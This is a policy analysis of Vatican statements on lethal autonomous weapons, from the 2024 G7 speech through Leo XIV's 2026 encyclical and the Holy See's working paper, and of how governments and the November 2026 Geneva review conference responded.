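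Catholic News Agency's *Vatican again calls for a moratorium on killer robots* (2024) reported that Archbishop Balestrero addressed the Group of Governmental Experts on 26 August 2024, less than three months after the G7 speech, and repeated that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. He also renewed the call for a binding instrument and an immediate moratorium in the meantime, which Francis had left out of his speech. The footnotes in the text reproduced in Catholic News World's *Vatican's UN Observer, Archbishop Balestrero, Calls for a Ban on Lethal A.I* (2024) cite both the G7 address and the 2021 working paper. The Catholic Herald reported that Balestrero also adopted Francis's distinction between a choice and a decision.

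Balestrero quoted the official English version of the speech, so he used its weaker phrase, "proper human control", before an audience for whom "meaningful human control" is a technical term. The weaker phrase did not signal a change of policy, since the Holy See had used "meaningful human control" in 2021 and used it again in a UN statement of 22 May 2025, two weeks after the election of Leo XIV. In that statement the Holy See (2025) also backed a treaty prohibiting autonomous weapons by 2026, the deadline the UN secretary-general had proposed.

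Balestrero made one argument that Francis had not. He welcomed a conference on autonomous weapons held in Vienna in April 2024 as evidence of a growing "conscience publique" that states cannot ignore. The phrase recalls the Martens clause, which has appeared in treaties on the law of war since 1899. It says that people not covered by a specific rule are still protected by the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. If the public finds killing by machine abhorrent, that could carry some legal weight even before there is a treaty on autonomous weapons. Lawyers disagree about how much, and few think the clause can outlaw a weapon by itself.

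The Holy See's requests in this period varied in scope. In another statement to a UN committee, it welcomed the secretary-general's proposal to prohibit autonomous weapons "that operate without human control or supervision". Such a ban could leave out a weapon that picks its own targets while an operator watches and can call it off. Many governments would consider that weapon supervised, but Francis's sentence would still rule it out because the machine chooses the targets.

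### *Antiqua et nova*

In January 2025 the Vatican's offices for doctrine and for culture published *Antiqua et nova*, a long note, approved by Francis, on the relationship between artificial and human intelligence. The note covers many subjects, including education, work and health care, and gives only a few paragraphs to war. Those paragraphs repeat the G7 appeal, including the sentence about machines and killing, and add the peace message's point that autonomous weapons lack the human capacity for moral judgement.

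The note also makes two points that were not in the G7 speech. The first is that autonomous weapons make war easier to wage, which works against the principle that war must be a last resort in self-defence. Tomasi had raised the same concern about drones in 2013. The second concerns scale. The note moves from machines that can kill precisely on their own to machines capable of mass destruction, and it takes seriously some AI researchers' fear that the technology could threaten humanity's survival. That fear needs a separate argument, because it is not obvious that drones able to hunt one person are a step towards machines able to destroy a region.

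The Vatican kept using the older wording after Francis died in April 2025. At the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in February 2026, the Vatican diplomat Daniel Pacho again called for a moratorium. He said that new technologies were producing an "even more cold and detached approach to the immense tragedy of war", according to Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026). The phrase comes from Francis's peace message.

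### Leo XIV and the call to disarm AI

Leo XIV made AI the subject of his first encyclical, the most prominent kind of papal teaching letter. He signed *Magnifica humanitas* on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the condition of workers in industrial society. The Holy See Press Office's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) records that he spoke in person at the encyclical's launch ten days after signing it.

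The encyclical calls for the development and use of AI in warfare to be "subject to the most rigorous ethical constraints", a passage that Human Rights Watch's *Vatican urges strict regulation of artificial intelligence in war* (2026) highlights. This covers much more than Francis's passage on weapons, including software that recommends targets, plans supplies or analyses intelligence, whether or not a machine ever fires. But it calls for constraints rather than a ban, and a general staff could accept rigorous constraints on nearly everything it already does.

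At the launch Leo said that AI "needs to be disarmed". Mares reports in *Pope Leo XIV tells Vatican press conference AI must be ‘disarmed’ for* that he had come to believe this after talking to people in the industry, among them "very troubling voices" who warned of autonomous weapons beyond effective human governance. Disarming AI might mean keeping it out of weapons, ending the race to build it, or removing its power over people more generally.

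On 30 October 2026, two weeks before the CCW's next review conference, Leo again said that AI must be disarmed. He was addressing a meeting promoted by the Pontifical Academy for Life, which had launched the Rome Call. His reason, given in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita (30 ottobre 2026)* (Leo XIV, 2026), was that decisions affecting "human life, freedom, and the use of force" must remain subject to "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight". The mention of freedom suggests he was also thinking of courts, prisons and police, and it recalls the prisoner whose case Francis had cut from the spoken version of his speech. Leo then encouraged the states about to meet in Geneva "to take concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons", as Silverman reported.

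He also rejected proposals to give AI systems rights or legal personhood, because people harmed by a machine would then have to confront "a faceless entity". His reasoning is closer to Robert Sparrow's argument from responsibility than to Francis's argument from dignity.

Leo told the academy's guests that the "most urgent" task was to find international institutions that would put ethical principles into practice, according to Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026). He asked for shared standards, independent oversight and remedies for people who suffer harm. The Rome Call supplies a version of shared standards, but no independent oversight or remedies. Leo did not criticise the Rome Call, for which the academy had spent six years collecting signatures, but his remarks implied that principles were no longer what was missing.

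### The working paper of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. The Holy See's working paper, the most detailed version of its position so far, is dated 19 November, which was late to change any government's instructions.

The proposal has three parts:

1. **A moratorium now.** The Holy See repeats its call for a moratorium on both "the development and use of LAWS" while states negotiate.
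2. **A binding prohibition on some of these weapons.** It would apply to those that "target human beings" and to those "whose use can be expected to cause accidental human casualties", in the wording that Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems* quotes.
3. **Regulation of the rest.** Autonomous weapons outside those two groups would remain legal but subject to rules, according to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas que eligen* (2026), which draws on a Vatican News summary.

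The Holy See also revived its 2021 idea of an international organisation for AI. It argued that the experts' final report, which the group had adopted on 3 September, gave states enough shared knowledge to start building a legal framework.

Much of the reasoning repeats earlier teaching. Machines "can make only calculations", the Holy See wrote, and moral judgement also takes conscience and the recognition of others as people. In the extracts in Catholic World Report's *Holy See to UN weapons conference* (2026), it said that AI has made war "faster and more impersonal", partly by "reducing victims to data". It also repeated the 2014 claim that distinguishing civilians from combatants and judging proportionality require human virtues that no machine can exercise. Unlike the G7 speech, it warned about escalation. If both sides deploy autonomous weapons, their algorithms may react to each other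 in ways that neither side foresaw, and the fighting could spread before anyone can stop it. This argument does not depend on dignity or on any view about what machines can understand, so it may persuade a defence ministry that has no interest in the other arguments.

The Holy See did not address whether any war can be just. That same week Cardinal Michael Czerny, presenting the encyclical in Sofia, said that Leo considers just war theory superseded. The paper partly explains why one might reject war altogether and still negotiate over how to wage it, stating that peacekeeping and rebuilding after a war "also depend on how hostilities are conducted". For example, a town attacked by an autonomous weapon may find it harder to make peace with the people who deployed it.

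### What changed after the G7 speech

Francis asked for a ban on the use of all lethal autonomous weapons but did not specify a date or legal form. The working paper specifies a treaty and an order of events. Its moratorium also goes further than Francis's request by covering development. Its prohibition applies to the weapons themselves, so it would naturally be read as ruling out stockpiling too, which Francis's wording left open.

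The permanent ban covers fewer weapons, however. Automatic missile-defence guns on warships would normally be regulated rather than banned. This sensibly settles a case Francis had left open, and it gives the Holy See something to offer governments that already rely on such guns.

The Holy See's clause about accidental casualties is stricter than humanitarian law, which weighs civilian deaths against military advantage. The clause doesn't allow for that balance. If an autonomous weapon were set to destroy a bridge and its operators expected it to kill one passer-by, the weapon would fall under the ban, even though an officer who fired an ordinary missile at the same bridge might be acting lawfully. Governments that want these weapons will resist the clause, since very few weapons powerful enough to be useful can be expected never to kill a bystander.

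An autonomous weapon that attacks tanks is a harder case. Its target is a vehicle, so perhaps it does not "target human beings". The crew's deaths are hardly accidental, because anyone who destroys an occupied tank expects to kill the people inside. Neither half of the ban, taken literally, covers these deaths. Francis's sentence does cover them if choosing to destroy an occupied tank counts as choosing to take the crew's lives, as it surely should. A treaty could cover them by prohibiting autonomous attacks on any target with people in it, but it would then prohibit many of the weapons that armies most want.

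The standard of human control has improved. The official English text of the G7 speech called only for "proper" control, while the paper requires control that is "effective, self-aware and responsible". "Self-aware" is an odd adjective for control, and the Holy See probably means something closer to "informed", the word Leo used in October. Under either word, a government would have to show what the operator knew and could do.

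This matters most for systems that no version of the ban would cover. In its report on Balestrero's 2024 statement, the Catholic Herald described Habsora, software that Israel uses to identify bombing targets in Gaza, reportedly much faster than analysts can. If a person approves each strike, Habsora is not an autonomous weapon by the usual definition, and neither Francis's ban nor the Holy See's proposed prohibition applies to it. A requirement of informed control would apply, and an officer who has only seconds to check each target would not meet it.

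## How governments and arms-control campaigners responded

### The reception at the summit

The leaders at Borgo Egnazia received Francis warmly, applauding as he came in. According to Barone and Gagliardi, he went round the oval table in his wheelchair to greet each of them, then took his place between Meloni and the French president, Emmanuel Macron. President Javier Milei of Argentina embraced him, and US President Joe Biden had a long, whispered conversation with him, according to Dawn. After the speech Meloni told him that his words were "an inspiration to each of us". Barone reports in *Meloni* that she praised his "extraordinary message" at the closing press conference.

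None of these remarks was about weapons. Anything the leaders said about the ban came after the press had left. Canadian Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's published account of his own meeting with Francis deals with reconciliation with Indigenous peoples and the return of their cultural artefacts.

John Kirton, who directs the G7 Research Group in Toronto, compared Francis's appearance with the 2005 summit at Gleneagles in Scotland, the last at which he thought this kind of star power had led to action. The leaders there cancelled $40 billion of debt owed by 18 of the world's poorest countries. But the Associated Press noted in *Pope Francis becomes first pontiff to address a G7 summit* (2024), published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, that a London concert before Gleneagles had drawn over a million people, and that the leaders in Puglia faced no such pressure. Francis was also asking for something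 harder, because countries that give up a weapon have to worry that a rival will gain by it, while rich countries that forgive a debt do not.

### The communiqué

In their communiqué, issued the same day, the G7 leaders thanked Francis for his presence and "his contribution", but did not say what that contribution was. Near the end of the section on technology, they recognised "the need for a framework for responsible development and use" of military AI and encouraged more states to endorse two voluntary documents: a political declaration on military AI and autonomy that the United States launched in 2023, and a "Call to Action" from a conference in The Hague that year. They also wanted military AI to comply with international law, "particularly international humanitarian law".

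In its paragraph on military AI, the G7 did not call for a ban on autonomous weapons or mention human control. It assumed that armies would use AI and asked them only to do so responsibly.

The Associated Press judged that the final statement "largely reflected" Francis's concerns. This is fair for jobs and the courts, since the leaders acknowledged the effects of software that predicts reoffending, but not for weapons. Even on reoffending, the speech the leaders heard probably had no influence, because Francis had cut that example from the version he read aloud.

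There is also no evidence that the communiqué's military paragraph was a reply to Francis. Agence France-Presse saw a draft that Friday, and the sentence quoted in its report in The Citizen, *Pope calls at G7 for ban on 'lethal autonomous weapons'*, is the same in the final text. Officials normally settle most of a G7 communiqué before the leaders meet, so the sentence was probably there before Francis spoke.

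### What campaigners made of the speech

Campaigners had sought a ban on autonomous weapons for over a decade. Human Rights Watch helped to found the Stop Killer Robots coalition in 2013. Another founder, the Dutch peace organisation PAX, grew partly out of the Catholic movement Pax Christi. In 2023 Christian, Buddhist and Muslim groups joined a statement calling for "urgent united action against killer robots".

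Governments and arms-control campaigners have published little comment on the speech itself. The clearest example came nearly two years later, in May 2026, when Human Rights Watch welcomed Leo XIV's encyclical and quoted Francis's sentence about machines and killing as part of the same tradition. It urged undecided states to take the Vatican's position into account. It also said Francis had addressed an "existential threat", a stronger phrase than any in his three sentences on weapons.

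The campaigners want a treaty, which Francis did not request in his G7 address. They would also let armies keep some autonomous weapons under strict rules, while he proposed a ban on use with no exceptions. He gave them a good quotation, but they were not going to replace their proposal with his.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, had also asked for a treaty before the speech, calling on states in 2023 to conclude one by 2026. When they renewed the appeal in August 2026, they warned that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line: the autonomous targeting of humans by machines", according to The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*. The warning resembles Francis's language, but Guterres had been calling these weapons "morally repugnant" since 2018 and did not need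 to take the idea from him.

### Whether existing law is enough

Participants in the debate disagree about whether the general legal rules give commanders and engineers enough guidance on autonomous weapons, but none claims that these weapons are outside the law.

Russia says existing international law is enough to govern autonomous weapons, and it has a reasonable argument. An officer who cannot tell whether a weapon will hit soldiers or civilians may not launch it, whether it is a drone or a mortar. States that joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also check that any new weapon is lawful before they adopt it. On this view, a special treaty would at best repeat these duties, and at worst might suggest that whatever it failed to mention was allowed. In a 2024 working paper, Russia also argued that the experts' discussions must balance humanitarian concerns against the defence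 interests of states.

Supporters of a treaty reply that the people who wrote the law of war expected a person to apply it at the time of the attack. Suppose an officer sends a drone to search 200 square kilometres for armoured vehicles over six hours. He has to judge at the start whether the likely civilian harm is proportionate, but he does not know where the drone will find a target or who will be standing next to it. The ICRC warns in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users will probably not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where.

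Russia could answer that, in that case, the officer should not have sent the drone. But existing law doesn't say whether he could have sent it over 20 square kilometres, or for one hour, and there is no agreed method for deciding. In their 2023 *Joint call by the UN Secretary General*, the UN and ICRC argued that without a specific agreement "States can hold different views about how these general rules apply". This is the best reason for new rules, because it starts from the premise that the old ones apply. One army may decide that six hours is acceptable and another that it is a crime, and each can say in good faith that it is obeying the law.

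### Whether to ban or regulate

Very few governments have asked for what Francis asked for. Most of those that want new rules support a "two-tier" approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the design and use of the rest.

According to *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), an article on the legal news site Jurist, the UN and the ICRC want to ban autonomous weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and those that deliberately target people. The Holy See's proposal of November 2026 also combined prohibition with regulation, though it set a different boundary between the two.

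The ban on unpredictable weapons should be the easier one to agree on, because an army has little use for a weapon whose behaviour it can't predict. The practical difficulty is deciding how predictable a weapon must be. The ban on targeting people is harder to agree on because it would forbid an autonomous attack on enemy infantry even if every target was lawful and no civilian was within fifty kilometres. Supporters have to defend it on moral grounds, or on the practical ground that machines will keep mistaking civilians for soldiers.

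The strongest case for regulating autonomous weapons without banning them comes from Ukraine, where both armies jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. A drone that can finish an attack without a link keeps working. A government that fears invasion by a larger neighbour will be reluctant to give up such drones, especially if it doubts that the neighbour would do the same. It may accept limits on where and for how long they can search for targets, but not a ban.

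### How the G7 members divided

The United States would leave each state to impose its own controls in line with humanitarian law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting. It prefers voluntary norms to a treaty. The arguments for this position are better than campaigners usually admit. Governments can revise a voluntary norm in months when the technology changes, and a state that would never sign a treaty may still adopt the norm. Compliance with a treaty would also be hard to check, because a drone that waits for approval may differ from one that does not only in a software setting. A government that obeyed the treaty could therefore be bound by rules that its enemies secretly broke.

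A government can drop voluntary norms when they become inconvenient, which is most likely during a war, when they are most needed. Governments also break treaties, but doing so has diplomatic and legal consequences, and other states can point to the specific terms that were violated.

The American position hardened in UN General Assembly votes on autonomous weapons. The Assembly's resolutions express concern and arrange consultations, so a yes vote commits a government to very little. In December 2024, six months after the speech, 166 states voted in favour and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. In November 2025, 156 states supported a new resolution at the committee stage, but the United States, alone among G7 members, joined Russia in voting against it.

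These votes are poor evidence of papal influence. By the ICRC's count, 164 states had already supported the first such resolution before Francis spoke, so the number had hardly any room to rise. The one large change among the G7 was the opposite of what he wanted.

A working paper submitted to the CCW's annual meeting in November 2025 divided the G7 more clearly. Its sponsors are 42 parties to the treaty, including France, Germany and Italy, and two observer states, Kiribati and Thailand (UN, 2025). Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States did not sponsor it, and neither did the Holy See. As the Holy See's case shows, absence from the list of sponsors does not prove opposition, but the list does show which governments were willing to commit themselves.

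The sponsors declared that the "rolling text", a draft that the Dutch chairman of the Group of Governmental Experts had been revising, was a sufficient basis for negotiations. They endorsed the two-tier approach and "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is more flexible than "meaningful human control" because the amount of control can vary with the situation. They referred to "an instrument" but never called it legally binding. That may have made it easier for some governments to sign, but it left open whether the instrument would be binding, the question on which the talks broke down a year later.

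Italy, which had invited Francis to the G7, may have been more willing to sign the paper because of his speech, but nothing in the paper shows it. The sponsors justified their urgency by citing the UN secretary-general, the president of the ICRC and the Pact for the Future, a declaration that UN members adopted in September 2024. They did not cite the pope. France and Germany had favoured a two-tier approach since at least 2022.

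On 22 October 2026 the same three G7 members joined an Irish-led coalition of 50 states that went further by proposing 25 days of negotiations in Geneva during 2027. The talks would be spread over three sessions, with a draft protocol ready for that year's annual meeting. The British government, which has long argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient, did not join.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

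The expert group's three-year mandate was ending, and the Seventh Review Conference had to decide what would follow. The chairman told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus, according to a UN (2026) transcript. Magnus Løvold, who writes a newsletter for the pro-treaty organisation Lex International, called the report heavily watered down and blamed the United States and Russia.

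The conference opened on 16 November, and Russia delayed it on the first day by blocking the agenda. Seven states (Ireland, Brazil, Mexico, Panama, New Zealand, Austria and Belgium) wanted governments to negotiate a binding protocol within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). A larger group supported a deadline of 2028. By midweek, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

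That number includes governments that had promised nothing, because being "open to" something is not a commitment. In May, Human Rights Watch had given a higher figure of 130 states in favour of a binding instrument. That is more than the 128 parties to the CCW, so it must include some states with no say in the decision. On either count, a large majority of governments was at least willing to negotiate.

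A majority was not enough under the consensus rule. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how delegates weakened the text. By Thursday evening they had put its main parts in square brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday afternoon a "framework protocol" appeared, a term that hardly anyone in the room seemed to understand. During the night the majority gave up the protocol in stages. It first offered an instrument with both binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then dropped the presumption.

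At about two on Saturday morning, the text still included a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both phrases were gone, and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate". The conference ended just before five.

Løvold blames both powers in his title, and the United States had spent the week arguing for voluntary norms. But in his account of the last hours, Russia refused to change its position. Its head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

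Jurist reports that, under the final decision, the Group of Governmental Experts will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Any state can block the binding version at that stage, as Russia did this time.

### Progress or failure

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, and his foreign ministry called the outcome a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. The ICRC regretted that states had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Stop Killer Robots complained that the decision would delay a ban on autonomous weapons that attack people. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch called the outcome "disappointing" in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026). The political theorist Elke Schwarz called it a "damp squib".

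The Swiss have a better case on the wording than their critics admit, because in UN usage a mandate to "elaborate" can lead to a treaty. In 2019, on a proposal from Russia itself, the General Assembly created a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it adopted the convention five years later. This is also the first time the experts' task has been to produce an instrument rather than discuss what one might contain.

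Unlike the weapons experts, however, the cybercrime committee knew that it was writing a convention and could vote when consensus failed. Thöni told reporters that the coming work should establish which weapons states can forbid and which they can regulate, but a few hours earlier states had removed "prohibitions and restrictions" from the text because Russia would not accept the phrase. The ICRC's judgement of what the mandate secures is more accurate.

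A CCW protocol binds only the states that join it, so Russia could have let the majority negotiate and then stayed out. By blocking the mandate, it also avoided the pressure that a finished treaty would have put on it. Defenders of consensus make a serious point when they say that rules the main military powers reject will not protect anyone from those powers, but this does not explain why Russia needed to stop the others from negotiating.

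Løvold concludes that governments which want binding rules will have to make them outside the CCW. After the CCW failed to ban anti-personnel mines, a group of states negotiated their own treaty in 1997, and another group did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither. The mine treaty still changed the conduct of many armies and led to the destruction of millions of stockpiled mines, but Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left it, citing the threat from Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons made in the same way would face that problem from the start.
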